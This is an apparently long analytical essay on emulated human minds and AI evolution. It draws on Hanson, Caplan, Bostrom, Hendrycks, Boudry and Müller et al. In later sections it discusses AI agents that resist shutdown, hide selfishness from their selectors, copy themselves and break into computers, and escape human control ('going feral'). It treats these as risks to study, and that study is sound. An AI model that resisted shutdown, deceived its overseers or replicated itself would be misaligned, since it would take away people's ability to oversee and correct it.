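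Both concern people who carry tiredness from one week to the next, which an em need not do. According to figures from Hanson's book, quoted in the psychiatrist Scott Alexander's 2016 *Book Review* on Slate Star Codex, mental performance falls by about 0.1% per minute of work and recovers by 1% per minute of rest. An hour of work lowers performance by about 6%, and six minutes of rest restore it. Alexander also describes a way to avoid longer-term tiredness. A hospital saves a copy of a surgeon after she has slept well. It runs the copy until it tires, lets it finish its operation, deletes it, and starts again from the rested version for the next patient.

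Hardware costs also favour ems who work long hours. An hour of leisure takes as much computing as an hour of work at the same speed, so an employer who pays for an em's whole day gains from an eleventh hour of work if it produces anything without reducing output in the other ten.

### Poverty, selection or scheduling

People can work long hours without loving work. In another footnote to his 1994 essay, Hanson describes a simple model in which a person's satisfaction is a power of leisure times a power of consumption. Let *w* be the pay for working every waking hour, *L* the share of waking time kept free, and *a* and *b* the weights the person gives to leisure and consumption. With no other income and no fixed bills, the person maximises *L*ᵃ(*w*(1 − *L*))ᵇ by choosing *L* = *a*/(*a* + *b*), whatever the wage. Hanson uses the model to explain why people still work about as much as before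 despite being far richer.

Ems have a fixed bill, though, which is the cost *r* of their hardware. Subtracting it from income changes the answer to

*L* = (*a*/(*a* + *b*))(1 − *r*/*w*).

As the wage falls towards the cost of the hardware, free time shrinks to nothing, even for someone who loves leisure. An American who works 1,800 hours a year and sleeps eight hours a night keeps about 69% of waking time free. We can use that share as *a*/(*a* + *b*) if we ignore the bills people have today. If working every waking hour pays four times the hardware bill, the top of the range Hanson predicted for em wages, this person would work about 7.7 hours a day, seven days a week. If it pays only a third more than the bill, they would work about 13 hours a day.

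At the top of Hanson's range, a 12-hour day would require founders who care much less than average about leisure, while near the bottom almost anyone would work that long. Ems who work long hours out of need may therefore have quite ordinary personalities.

Employers could also get constant work out of people who love holidays. In another of Alexander's examples, one em spends every day on holiday. Each morning the firm makes a thousand copies of her, works them for 24 hours and deletes them. Every copy remembers a life of leisure and starts work cheerful, yet 99.9% of the firm's ems are working at any moment. This arrangement selects for people who don't mind ending after a day, largely regardless of their attitude to work. It suits only tasks that don't require remembering the previous day's work. In *The Age of Em*, using short-lived copies, called spurs, cuts costs by a factor of two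 or three but loses the chance for them to learn from what they do.

### What might come after the workaholics

Hanson thinks most of these ems would be glad to exist. He expects them to be poor, but free of hunger, pain, sickness and dirt, with jobs that are mostly at least a little interesting. The economist Bryan Caplan (Econlib, 2016) thinks this greatly overstates how good their lives would be. He argues that parents whose child was destined for a subsistence wage would take no comfort in hearing that almost every human before the last few centuries earned no more.

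Alexander accepts that an em economy could be full of people who are happy to work eighteen hours a day, but he worries that competition would not stop there. He thinks that even the small adjustments to minds in *The Age of Em* could remove most of what people do besides work. Some existing drugs already suppress sexual desire. Stimulants already narrow attention, and their main drawbacks, addiction and harm to health, would matter little for a worker who has no body and whom the firm can restore from a backup. If an em lawyer began to wonder about philosophy while working on a contract, her employer could raise the dose. By controlling the part of her brain that produces pleasure, the employer could also make her want nothing except the task in front of her.

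Alexander sees these workers as a step towards what he calls the Ascended Economy, an idea he draws from the philosopher Nick Land. He imagines a battery company that replaces its workers with robots, its inventor with a search algorithm and its chief executive with software. Banks run by algorithms then replace its shareholders, and similar companies replace its customers. Each change raises profits, and the economy keeps growing even when it no longer serves anyone. He sees almost no interesting difference between that economy and one run by fully adjusted ems.

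*The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) had already described two such outcomes. In "All-Work-And-No-Fun", workers are still conscious but spend their lives on repetitive drudgery, because humour, love, games and art no longer help anyone compete. In "Mindless Outsourcers", uploads stop doing their own arithmetic and buy it from a specialised module, then do the same with language and finally with decisions. Some uploads prefer to think for themselves, as some people prefer to grow their own vegetables, but they lose to cheaper rivals. A rich and technologically advanced society might end up with nobody conscious in it. Bostrom argues that nobody has good grounds for confidence that evolution will avoid these outcomes, though he does not predict either one.

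Bostrom also considers the hopeful reply that play and art might last because they are hard to fake and so advertise good qualities. Many apparently useless behaviours and traits, from dancing to the peacock's tail, may have survived for this reason. But he notes that many of these displays exist to attract mates, whom copied minds don't need. If an auditor could inspect a mind directly, display would also be a wasteful way to prove one's worth. And some displays are not worth saving, such as those in the American Northwest, where rival chiefs once competed by publicly destroying wealth.

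### Hanson's defence of daydreaming

Hanson replied to Alexander in *Alexander on Age of Em*, on his blog Overcoming Bias. He mainly argues that human habits arose because they helped our ancestors compete, so removing them is likely to do damage. Breaks make people more productive, and the benefit does not seem to depend much on how motivated they are. People whose minds wander neglect the immediate task, but they can notice problems and opportunities that nobody assigned to them. Workers who attend only to their tasks often lose out to colleagues who build relationships and handle office politics, and love and sex help people form such relationships. He adds that Alexander, who has a demanding full-time job and also writes long essays, is the kind of person em employers would copy more or less unaltered.

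This argument is persuasive for ems whom engineers can barely alter, and Hanson limits it to them, giving no assurance about the longer term. A reader's comment below his reply explains why the period before engineers can alter ems much might be short. A firm that found a way to run an em on 10% less computing power could license it to a whole industry and collect a share of the wages until somebody improved on it. With rewards that large, many people would look for improvements.

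The reply also defends a pastime only as long as it is productive. To see what very busy people give up, Hanson compared how Americans spend weekdays and weekends in a post on Overcoming Bias. They slept a little less on weekdays, 8.4 hours against 9.3, and spent as long on grooming. But they socialised for only about half as long, 33 minutes against 64, and spent less than a third as long on religion. These are averages for everyone aged 15 and over, many of whom have no job, but they suggest that the social ties Hanson defends as productive are among the first things people give up when work takes up the day.

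### Could laws change which habits pay?

The bioethicist James Hughes objected that Hanson treated selection as if nobody could alter it. In a 2006 email debate, the two argued over which laws might help. Hughes proposed that nobody should work more than 50 hours a week, even if stimulants made longer hours possible, and that every upload should spend at least 30% of its computing time on its own interests. He also wanted to ban drugs and chips that make workers loyal. A 50-hour limit could change who gets copied, because people willing to work 84 hours would no longer have an advantage, and employers would look for people who do more in each hour.

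Hanson replied that he had started with a lightly regulated world because economists usually start with the simplest case. He was open to regulation but doubted that it could be enforced. If hardware for each worker costs $1 a year and the legal minimum wage is $100 a year, an upload called John Smith who needs 10,000 workers would pay $1 million a year to hire them legally. Secretly copying himself would cost $10,000 a year plus the expense of hiding the computers, and his copies wouldn't report him. The same reasoning applies to limits on hours. Hughes thought that better surveillance technology could make enforcement affordable, and the two agreed that enforcement would need some form of global governance.

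Bostrom reached a similar conclusion. He would tax outsourcing and subsidise minds that keep their leisure and inner life, but a single country that did so would fall behind countries that did not. Only a world order with one decision-making power at the top, which he calls a singleton, could sustain the policy. A singleton could be a democratic world government or something as loose as a shared moral code that enforces itself. He doubts that free markets would be enough even if everyone wanted minds with leisure and an inner life to survive, because each person would leave others to pay for them.

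### Hard work and honesty

Devotion to work is a different trait from trustworthiness, so someone who loves working 12 hours a day can still be a swindler. Psychologists measure the two traits separately. *Incremental Validity of Character Strengths as Predictors of Job Performance* treats productive and counterproductive behaviour at work as different outcomes.

There is some evidence that honesty and productivity are positively correlated. According to *Criterion validity of the 10 personality aspects for performance in South Africa*, a recent meta-analysis by Sackett and colleagues suggests that personality tests used as a disguised measure of integrity predict job performance as well as cognitive ability tests do. If honest people are more productive, selecting good workers would raise average honesty too. But an employer can count only the dishonesty it discovers, so a cheat who is never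 caught may get excellent reviews. The evidence also comes from ordinary employees, so it may not apply to founders.

Hanson gives two other reasons to expect decent behaviour that don't depend on loving work. Most ems in *The Age of Em* have lived for 50 years or more of their own time, and older people lie less, commit fewer crimes and trust others more. Hanson also suggested in 1994 that lenders could refuse credit to any em if another copy in her clan had deliberately defaulted. A patient clan would then have good reason to repay its loans, but not to deal fairly with people who couldn't punish it this way.

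## Would owners copy the most obedient people?

Bryan Caplan thinks the makers of ems would value obedience above almost any other quality. Reviewing *The Age of Em* on Econlib in June 2016, he asked why they would not mostly copy "humble workaholics with minimal personal life" who serve an employer without complaint. Hanson, his friend and colleague at George Mason University, disagreed, and the two argued about it on their blogs all summer and on stage in New York in October. The disputed trait, which they usually called docility, is a readiness to do what an owner or employer asks without resistance.

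### Caplan's argument

Hanson complained that he could not find an argument behind the claim, so in July Caplan set one out in five steps.

1. Most people would not see ems as human, so the law would not treat them as human either.
2. Humans would at first decide whose brains to copy and what conditions the copies wake up in. Without moral or legal barriers they would follow their own interests, and slavery would be one of their options.
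3. Morals and law aside, an owner has only one selfish reason not to treat workers as slaves, which is not knowing what they can do. This reason is weaker still if the owner can pick docile people to begin with.
4. Copying removes the ignorance. The owner makes a few dozen trial copies, gives them life-or-death reasons to excel, and sees what they achieve. Every later copy must do as well or suffer horrible pain.
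5. Humans would keep control. Treating ems kindly would cost more and more as the em economy grew, and docile workers don't organise rebellions.

Caplan concluded that a large majority of ems would in effect be slaves "with little human personality". In a later post on Econlib, he argued that docile slaves are the most profitable kind because their owners need not spend anything on frightening them. Slave owners once sent rebellious slaves to "breakers" to make them docile, and scanning the brain of someone already docile would be quicker. Caplan doubts that ems would be conscious, so he regards this as a good future in which humans are rich and safe and nobody suffers.

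The fourth step is the most original. Caplan pointed out on Econlib that an owner who threatens to execute every slave below the 90th percentile of output will have to execute 90% of them. Past owners therefore had to set modest quotas, which able slaves could meet without working their hardest. An owner of a thousand copies of one person could set the quota just below what that person can do, and would seldom have to carry out the threat.

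### Would people see ems as human?

Caplan expects people to treat ems worse than they treat other mammals, and more like video game characters. Five experiments in *Public Skepticism about AI Consciousness* give this some support. The 3,455 participants imagined meeting future AI systems that they could not tell apart from humans, and on average they rated even the most advanced system about as conscious as an ant. They gave higher ratings to an exact digital copy of a human brain, and the largest increase was for an AI that had gradually changed from a human while keeping its memories. Opinions about the more advanced systems varied widely.

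Americans are more protective when told to assume that the AI can feel. In the *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey*, 76% agreed that sentient AIs should be protected from retaliatory punishment, and 82% wanted them protected from people who would deliberately cause them pain. Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2024) reported much lower support for legal rights, 38%, in a later round. So the fate of ems might depend on whether the public believed they could suffer. The median forecast among experts surveyed for *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) was that 60% of citizens would believe in digital minds ten years after the first one appeared. Even disbelief might not produce the indifference that Caplan expects. PRISM's researcher profile *Lucius Caviola* mentions experiments in which people refused to "harm" an AI in economic games although they believed it was not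 conscious.

Hanson himself objects that the first scans would destroy the brain. In *Caplan Debate Status* on Overcoming Bias, he argues that either the first people scanned see ems as human and expect decent treatment, or somebody kills them against their will. He expects the first people scanned to be well-paid volunteers at the peak of their careers, living in countries that forbid slavery. Few such people would agree to die so that their copies could be enslaved.

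This protects ems less than it seems to. Hanson expects scans of the most promising young children to follow soon afterwards, and a child's consent would mean much less. He also concedes that if the law ever allowed slavery, copies of a single enslaved em could fill every slave's job. A reader of Caplan's post asked why owners wouldn't copy people who enjoy serving others. Such people might volunteer gladly and would be just as docile as Caplan predicts.

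### What trial copies can't reveal

Hanson answered the fourth step most fully in *Oarsman Pay Parable*, also on Overcoming Bias. A boss who can watch every rower in a galley can whip anyone who slackens. If he sees only the ship's speed, he must punish the whole crew or nobody. If he sees only the day it arrives, that day depends on so much besides effort that a rower gains little by pulling harder. Harsher punishments strengthen the incentive, but if these other factors matter enough, even the harshest will fail.

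Workers also know things that their boss doesn't. A captain must judge whether to wait in port for more cargo, and an owner far away can't easily tell a wise delay from a lazy one. To get the captain to act on what he sees, the owner has to pay him extra, which economists call an information rent. Angry workers can do damage that is hard to trace. An owner could use trial copies of a lawyer to measure how fast she drafts contracts, but the trials wouldn't show whether one of her copies later noticed a dangerous clause and kept quiet.

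Caplan replies that terror works even for complex tasks if the workers can't quit. Stalin's nuclear scientists worked under threat of death and quickly built him a bomb. Hanson noted that Soviet and Nazi slave labour was not known for high productivity, but Caplan thinks this was because the camps existed mainly to crush enemies. The scientists show that frightened people can do brilliant work. But it is unusually easy to check whether a bomb works, and Hanson's theory allows for threats to work when the boss can measure the result.

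An owner of copies could also check them against one another, for example by giving the same case to five copies of the lawyer and punishing any whose work falls short. This would multiply the cost by five, and it would fail if all five resented the owner equally and hid the same things.

Ems' speed also makes them harder to supervise. In a comment on Caplan's post, Peter McCluskey imagined a human owner who checks on the workers once a day. Ordinary ems would go three or four years of their own time between checks, like sailors on the longest voyages of a few centuries ago, and top managers would go for millennia. He thought a company under close human control would lose to one whose managers had more freedom, or to one that ems had founded.

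The owner could pause the ems while reading their work, but then competitors would get ahead. The owner could instead appoint em overseers who run as fast as the workers, but would then have to rely on the overseers. Hanson warns that it is hard to give junior bosses good incentives when senior bosses can't see what's happening. Obedience alone wouldn't help much, because a worker who goes three years without instructions has to use her own judgement. The owner would need people who stay loyal and careful when nobody is watching.

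### Slavery, debt and the history of both

Would self-interested owners choose slavery at all? In *The Future of Slavery*, a research review posted on Overcoming Bias, Hanson treats control over a person's actions, income and pain as separate rights and describes four ways of dividing them.

- **Full control.** The owner dictates the work and enforces it with pain, as in a silver mine or a cotton field.
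- **Mixed control.** The slave decides many of the details, rarely suffers punishment and keeps some of the income. Household slaves and those with complex jobs often worked this way, and some eventually bought their freedom.
- **Debt.** The worker must repay a loan or hand over a share of income, but is mostly free to choose a job and a home.
- **Ransom.** The worker, or the worker's friends and family, buy the rights back, often with borrowed money.

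Full control suits simple work that an overseer can watch. Hanson expects most em jobs to be complex, and for those he thinks "debt should be good enough". An em who will lose her hardware if she misses a payment has a strong reason to work, and her lender doesn't need to know how she does it. The choice between control and debt also affects who gets copied, because an overseer who dictates every action wants people who don't resist, whereas a lender wants people who earn well and repay, even if they argue with their manager.

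Hanson got some of the history wrong. In *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, the economic historian Bradley Hansen (2016) corrected his claim that slaves made up about 10% of the population of the American South. The true share ranged from 25% in Tennessee to 57% in South Carolina. Hansen knew of no historian who equates indentured servitude with slavery. He also questioned Hanson's claim that white men fathered only 1–2% of slave babies. As many as 10% of former slaves told African-American interviewers that their father was white, and nobody knows the real figure. He added that the South had well-developed credit markets, which helped people buy slaves.

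The point about credit matters most for ems. Hanson suggested that Southern owners may have kept their slaves rather than turning them into debtors because credit markets failed, or because full control was especially productive on plantations. If credit worked well, it is more likely that coercion was profitable, which Hanson already thought more plausible. Econlib's *Jeff Hummel on the Wealth of Slaves and Slave Owners* cites an estimate by Fogel and Engerman that planters gained $10 million in 1850 alone by making slaves work harder and longer than they would have chosen.

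Slavery can therefore supply a large part of a region's labour when the work is routine and easy to watch. Some em work might be like that. Each spur exists for one short task, and if thousands of them do the same task, their owner can easily see which ones fall behind.

### Is there any profit in owning a poor worker?

Owning a worker is profitable only if hiring a free one would cost more. Hanson makes this point in *Min Em Wage Enslaves?* on Overcoming Bias, with an example from the economist Paul Krugman. Serfdom had faded from crowded Europe by 1300, when a free labourer earned little more than he needed to live. It took hold in Russia mainly in the sixteenth century. Gunpowder had made the steppe safe to settle, so land was plentiful and labour scarce, and landowners wanted to stop peasants from bargaining for better terms.

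Let *w* be the yearly wage of a free em and *r* the yearly cost of running her. Let *s* be the extra cost of guarding and supervising a slave, and *d* the value of the work lost because slaves are less motivated. Owning beats hiring only if

*w* − *r* > *s* + *d*.

In Hanson's example, free ems earn $100 a year and cost $10 a year to run, so an owner who forces an em to work profits as long as guards and poor motivation cost less than $90. If wages fell to $10.01, two cents' worth of supervision would wipe out the gain. Hanson concludes that a minimum wage for ems could backfire by tempting people to copy ems secretly and force them to work. Letting wages fall to near subsistence would remove most of that temptation.

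But his own forecast is not quite that low, with wages of up to four times the cost of hardware. If hardware costs $10, the wage could reach $40, leaving an owner up to $30 to spend on coercion. A reader's comment on *The Future of Slavery* describes a way to make coercion cheaper. The owner raises one em under brutal punishment and then copies her. The copies start out afraid, and the cost of frightening the original is spread over all of them.

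Low wages would also protect ems from being owned, because hardware and energy would already take nearly everything they earn, leaving too little for an owner to profit.

### Does docility pay?

Hanson found no data on how docility affected the price of slaves in the American South. Buyers paid more for men, for light-skinned slaves, for those who knew a craft, and for a guarantee that the slave was not ill and would not run away. They paid less for older slaves and for those whose owners had chosen to sell them. Some of these differences may reflect a concern with docility, since a guarantee against running away is partly a guarantee of obedience, and buyers may have suspected that owners sold the slaves who gave them trouble. So the price data are only weak evidence that buyers cared little about docility.

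Hanson did find out how docility relates to the Big Five personality traits. Psychologists group it with being "submissive, dependent, pliant" under passivity. Passive people tend to be more neurotic, more agreeable and less open to experience, and the link with neuroticism is the strongest. In most jobs today, he writes, neurotic people are less productive and agreeable people are more productive, while the effect of openness depends on the job. Employers who selected for productivity would therefore favor less docile people by avoiding neuroticism, the trait with the strongest link, but more docile people by favoring agreeableness.

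Hanson drew on dozens of articles about what makes workers productive for his book. He writes in *Caplan Audits Age of Em* that none of them suggested "robot-like" people do best, and that the most productive people he knows are nothing like that. Caplan objects that this kind of evidence comes from workers who are free to quit.

Caplan also has a good argument based on the number of candidates. According to The Mamaroneck Review's *What happens when the robots take over?*, he said in the October debate that a normal employer chooses among five people, but the makers of ems could choose among seven billion. Even if docile people are usually mediocre workers, a few will be superb.

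On a bell curve, the world's thousand most productive people average roughly 5.3 standard deviations above the mean. Makers of ems who considered only the most docile tenth of humanity would still have 800 million people to choose from. The most productive thousand of these would average about 4.9 if docility were unrelated to productivity, and about 4.5 if the correlation between the two were −0.2. Owners could therefore find docile founders of extraordinary ability. But a competitor who ignored docility would have workers 0.4 to 0.8 standard deviations more productive, so the docile clans would win only if their obedience saved enough on supervision to make up the difference.

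Hanson doubts that docility would save owners so much. He argues in *My Caplan Turing Test* that it could matter more than other qualities only if em slaves rebelled often and at great cost, and in that case free workers would have a large advantage over slaves. Owners could avoid the rebellions by choosing extremely docile people, but would then lose creativity, initiative and the ability to persuade others, so free workers would again do better. This is a good argument against extreme docility, but it leaves room for a moderate amount. In *Caplan on Age of Em*, Hanson allows that ems might be somewhat more submissive than today's workers, who already put up with far more ranking and orders than most foragers or farmers would have.

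The second of Caplan's five steps is the soundest, since somebody must decide whom to copy and could choose badly. The first is uncertain, because public sympathy might go either way. The third and fourth hold for uniform tasks that an owner can measure, but fail for work that requires judgement. The fifth is doubtful, because it is hard to keep control of workers who live through years between inspections. If the law allowed it, slavery might therefore be common in short, routine jobs, and ems in other jobs might be somewhat more compliant than people are now. The exchange does not show that most ems would have little human personality.

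### Obedient to whom?

At the public debate, held on 17 October 2016 at the Soho Forum in New York, Hanson defended the resolution "Robots will eventually dominate the world and eliminate human abilities to earn wages", and Caplan opposed it. Caplan argued that the makers of ems would scan docile, efficient people who would never kill humans, much as breeders turned wolves into dogs. Hanson expected the makers to choose the most productive people. The journalist Lenore Skenazy (2016), in *What Will Happen When the Robots Take Over?*, took this to mean "cutthroats", which was her own word. In the audience poll, as many people moved towards the resolution as moved away from it.

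The two men drew very different conclusions about the danger to humanity. In his June review, Caplan supposed that each generation of ems had a 0.5% chance of seizing everything humans own. The chance that at least one of *n* generations does so is 1 − 0.995ⁿ, which reaches 40% after about 100 generations. Since ems live through millennia in one human year, he put the risk at around 40% a year if ems were as Hanson described them. The calculation assumes that every generation poses the same risk and that no generation's choice affects the next. Caplan himself expected ems to be docile, in which case he thought they would pose no serious threat even in the long run.

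Hanson replied that he had only offered "a reasonable hope" that ems would leave humans alone, because both would depend on the same legal and financial systems. After the debate, Caplan wrote on Econlib that Hanson had admitted to a 30% chance that ems would exterminate mankind within a year of their creation. Hanson commented below the post that he had meant 30% as an upper limit ("at most, not at least"), but wasn't sure what he had said. In a later debate about AI in general, described in Shapira's *Robin Hanson and Liron Shapira Debate AI X-Risk*, Hanson put the probability of doom below 1%, but that figure was not about ems.

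Caplan's docile ems would be safe for humanity only if the people who commanded them were, because a worker who never resists would also obey orders to harm others. Compliance can therefore make an em more trustworthy to its owner but less trustworthy to everyone else.

Today a dishonest employer needs help from staff, and some of them may refuse. Suppose a fraud needs 20 accountants, each with a 10% chance of refusing. If they are unrelated people who decide independently, the chance that at least one refuses is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. If they are 20 copies of one person and all decide alike, the chance is only 10%, and lower still if the employer chose that person for her obedience.

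Jan Mikkelsen, a reader who commented on Caplan's argument, compared the owners of ems to the god kings of early civilisations, who owned whole societies as slaves. Mikkelsen thought that religion eventually restrained such rulers by making them feel bad about abusing their people, and asked what would restrain someone with a private society of ems. Human rulers also depend on soldiers and officials who may disobey, a limit that a ruler whose ems were all docile would not face.

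Obedience may not even protect the owner. An em who obeys whoever controls her hardware will obey a thief who has copied her file. An owner worried about theft would prefer ems who are loyal to one person, but those ems would be no safer for anyone else. Outsiders are safest with workers who will refuse some orders, and an owner who copies only the most compliant people selects against that quality. Training an AI model to seek its user's approval might do the same. Owners would have a selfish reason to copy people who sometimes refuse only if courts, insurers or customers made them pay for the harm their ems did.

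## Would ruthless personalities spread?

An obedient copy does harm when her owner tells her to, but a ruthless one is ready to harm or deceive others for gain without being told. Some researchers think competition rewards ruthlessness even when nobody wants it, though they usually argue this about AI in general. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Dan Hendrycks (2023) predicts that the most influential AI agents will be selfish, even if some developers succeed in building unselfish ones.

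### Hendrycks's argument

Hendrycks, who works at the Center for AI Safety, starts from the premises that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour and that it may come to dominate AI development.

Hendrycks supports the premise about AI with Lewontin's three conditions. AI agents will differ because companies adapt them to different jobs. New agents will resemble old ones because developers copy, modify or imitate whatever worked. And some agents will spread further than others. Few people would dispute any of this. It is harder to show that humans will lose control over which agents spread. He argues that competition will cause this, because companies that hold back from handing work to AI will lose business to those that don't. In his scenario, a company checks its AI's work carefully at first. After months without finding a mistake, it stops checking to save money. Then it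 gives the AI vaguer tasks, along with access to bank accounts and the power to hire and fire.

Hendrycks expects selfish agents to win because they have more options. Suppose one firm tells its agent never to break the law, while a rival tells its agent only to avoid getting caught. The rival's agent can do everything the law-abiding agent can, and can also break the law when that helps. He adds that agents that are harder to switch off will outlast others, and that some agents may sell well just by appearing useful.

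Having more options can't hurt an agent acting alone, since the best choice from a longer list can't be worse than the best choice from a shorter one. But it can hurt when other people decide how to treat the agent. A client who knows that his lawyer would steal from him if she could get away with it won't let her hold his money, so a lawyer with stricter principles gets the better-paid work. Weak principles are an advantage mainly when nobody can detect them.

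The premise about evolution uses "selfish" in a broad sense. Hendrycks calls behaviour selfish if it helps an agent's own information spread, often at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends any harm. He says an AI that takes over a person's job is often selfish in this sense. Almost any successful em would then be selfish, including a kind and honest lawyer whose copies put other lawyers out of work. A population can therefore be selfish in this sense without being ruthless, though some of his examples from nature are closer to ruthlessness. Lions, for example, often kill cubs fathered by rivals so that the mothers will mate again sooner, and by one estimate this accounts for a quarter of cub deaths.

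Animals and people also help one another, but Hendrycks doubts that this would protect humans from AI. People return favours and guard their reputations because they expect to need others again, but humans may eventually have nothing that AI needs. Animals make sacrifices for close relatives, but humans are more closely related to cows than to any AI. Hendrycks also argues that intelligent agents' ability to reason about right and wrong would protect humans only if reason can discover moral truths, those truths are good for humans, and the agents choose to act on them.

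Ems would start with an advantage because they already have an ordinary person's morals and attachments, so they don't need to discover that harming people is wrong. But an em may not act on that belief when doing so requires a big sacrifice, and people already vary a great deal in how willing they are to make such sacrifices.

### The comparison with domestication

Boudry and Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine?* (*Philosophical Studies*, 2025) that Lewontin's conditions also hold when a farmer breeds cattle. Breeders have made many kinds of dog meek and obedient, and people often kill dogs that attack humans, or keep those dogs from breeding. This is selection by Lewontin's definition, yet it produces the opposite of selfishness. Hendrycks knows the difference between breeding and natural selection but sets it aside because it has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and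 Friederich answer that it matters a great deal for predicting which traits will spread. So far, humans decide which AI systems to develop and release, and they generally want helpful ones.

*The Selfish Machine?* calls a population domesticated if humans control its reproduction, whatever they use that control for. The paper notes that a domesticated system therefore need not be safe. Some breeders wanted vicious dogs and got them, and an army could breed AI to kill.

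Boudry and Friederich use aviation to examine whether competition between companies could produce dangerous AI even if nobody wanted it. Flying became safer while airlines competed fiercely. Passengers cared about safety, regulators insisted on it, and an airline with a bad record could go out of business. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed serious failures in the airline's security, and the resulting legal settlements contributed to its bankruptcy.

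A plane crash kills the customers who bought the tickets, but much ruthless behaviour harms somebody other than the customer. A client wants his lawyer to be honest with him, but may be happy for her to deceive the other side. Customers who choose ems in this way would favour those who are loyal to whoever pays them and ruthless towards everybody else. Boudry and Friederich say that safety improves when the law and customers' preferences demand it. Most of the demand for protecting outsiders would have to come from the law.

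They also consider the argument that selection could favor agents that hide their selfishness from the people choosing among them. They find it close to circular, because an agent that hides its selfishness is already selfish. For natural selection to have made AI systems selfish, they would have to become slightly more selfish over many generations without their designers noticing and selecting against it. This is a reasonable answer for AI that starts with no desires of its own, but it doesn't work for copied people. Some founders would be ruthless before being scanned and would have spent decades learning to seem pleasant, so one round of copying would be enough to spread them.

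Ems would also be closer to ordinary Darwinian evolution than AI systems are, because each em would inherit everything from a single original. Nobody knows how to transfer a trait such as cunning from one person's brain to another's. AI developers, by contrast, borrow improvements from one another and sometimes redesign a system from scratch, and Boudry and Friederich think natural selection has less influence when lines of descent are so tangled.

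The philosophers Boudry and Friederich do agree with Hendrycks about one case. If AI systems began copying themselves without human supervision and competed for computers and money, selection could make them selfish and hungry for power. The two philosophers call this "going feral", the term used when domestic animals escape and breed on their own.

### The exchange of 2026

In April 2026 the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) published *Evolvable AI*, a warning by two evolutionary biologists and an AI researcher. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish two kinds of scenario, much as Boudry and Friederich do. In "breeder" scenarios, humans set the standards and control reproduction. In "ecosystem" scenarios, selection arises in an open environment without anyone directing it. They fear that AI research is moving towards the ecosystem scenario.

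They also doubt that breeding AI is as safe as breeding animals. Farmers chose cows for their milk and sheep for their wool, and neither trait made the animals harder to control. Developers select AI for intelligence, the trait that has allowed humans to control other species. Others select AI too. In a passage that Boudry quotes in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, the three authors write that a firm may want docile AI, while online platforms reward systems that hold people's attention, criminals reward those good at attacking, and markets reward whichever arrives first.

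Boudry condensed his essay into a short reply in PNAS. He argues that having many breeders does not make selection blind, because thousands of independent farmers also bred dogs and crops. Since these breeders want different things, they are less likely to produce a single selfish type. An AI that keeps people scrolling may do harm, as cigarettes do, but the harm comes from the company's desire for profit. He also argues that intelligence doesn't bring a desire for power, since chess computers have become far stronger than any human player without becoming harder to control.

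Boudry is right that a human motive lies behind much of this harm, but the victims are harmed either way. Criminals who want copies of a gifted swindler will make them, whether or not a biologist would call the process blind. The chess example is also weak, since a chess program only has to choose moves on a board. An em lawyer has to understand and persuade people, and she could use those abilities to deceive her supervisor too.

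In *Reply to Boudry* (July 2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue that developers can only judge a complex AI by how it behaves, so their tests may miss rare but catastrophic failures. They also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, and others in which systems broke into computers to copy themselves. They accept that these systems had not evolved the ability, but think it makes uncontrolled evolution possible. They want regulators to act before the danger is certain, because some experts believe society could collapse.

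Boudry responds in *What Does AI Want?* that caution also does harm, as when opposition to nuclear power kept people burning coal and breathing its smoke. Breeders managed for thousands of years by looking only at an animal's appearance and behaviour. He mainly objects to the idea that AI has goals the way animals do. Evolution gave animals lasting drives tied to their own survival, while a language model, he writes, does nothing until somebody asks it a question, and its lies serve no interest of its own, even if they look like deception.

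Critics of this view can point to AI agents that now pursue tasks for hours or days. The view does not hold at all for copied people. An em would have a human's fear of death, ambition and resentment from the start, because the scan copies them. Boudry's best reason for being calm about today's AI is therefore a reason to worry more about ems.

The two sides agree on more than the exchange suggests. Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI, but thinks somebody will probably release it anyway. He expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, while Müller and colleagues fear that evolving AI could replace or dominate humans. Rana and Singh (2026) add in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* that regulators can't use the distinction between breeders and ecosystems until someone defines measurable thresholds for it.

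Ramsey and Tao (2026) also warn about the evolution of AI, but deny that selfishness is the source of the danger. Selection caused harm without selfishness in the simulated market run by Pilgrim and colleagues, where charging for long answers also ruined accuracy. No agent knew how the market paid, remembered earlier rounds or stood to gain by being wrong. Copied people could do similar damage. If firms copied whichever accountant finished fastest, they might fill the profession with honest people who never check their work, and clients could lose as much money as they would to thieves.

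### Who decides on copying?

Boudry argues in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026) that everything depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction. For ems, the controller could be an owner, a lender, the em herself or a thief.

An **owner** wants workers who don't steal from the firm. Towards everyone else, he wants whatever pays. If he sells pensions to people who don't understand them, he may profit from copying a salesman who has no qualms about misleading them. Let *g* be the gain from one deception, *p* the chance that a court holds the owner responsible, and *F* the fine. A purely selfish owner prefers the dishonest salesman whenever

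*g* > *pF*.

An owner who cares only about money won't be deterred from a crime that gains him $2,000 and carries a 5% chance of conviction unless the fine is at least $40,000. Owners who care about more than money will be more scrupulous, but they may earn less and copy fewer workers.

A lender favours people who earn well and repay their debts. It doesn't matter to the lender whether the money came from lawful work or fraud, unless the courts are likely to take it back. Lenders would thus select for the kind of honesty that benefits them. They would also have more reason to avoid reckless crooks, who tend to end up bankrupt or in prison, than patient ones.

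If the **em herself** decides, there is no breeder, and copying favours people who want more copies of themselves and can obtain hardware for them. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) studies a similar process in AI, where a system's traits spread according to how well earlier systems designed and propagated their descendants. Boudry and Friederich point out that such systems could plan their own evolution, so the process would not be blind. But they could plan for any purpose. An em choosing which of her copies to copy again might prefer those kindest to strangers or those most devoted to the clan. Among people who want copies, selection favours the productive if ems must buy their hardware in an honest market, but favours those willing to seize hardware if they can get it that way.

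A thief who stole an em's file to run in secret would look for useful skills, such as breaking into banks, in people who have few scruples or give in easily to threats. An em could also steal herself by escaping from her owner and running copies on other people's machines. In either case, the copies that last are those the police don't find.

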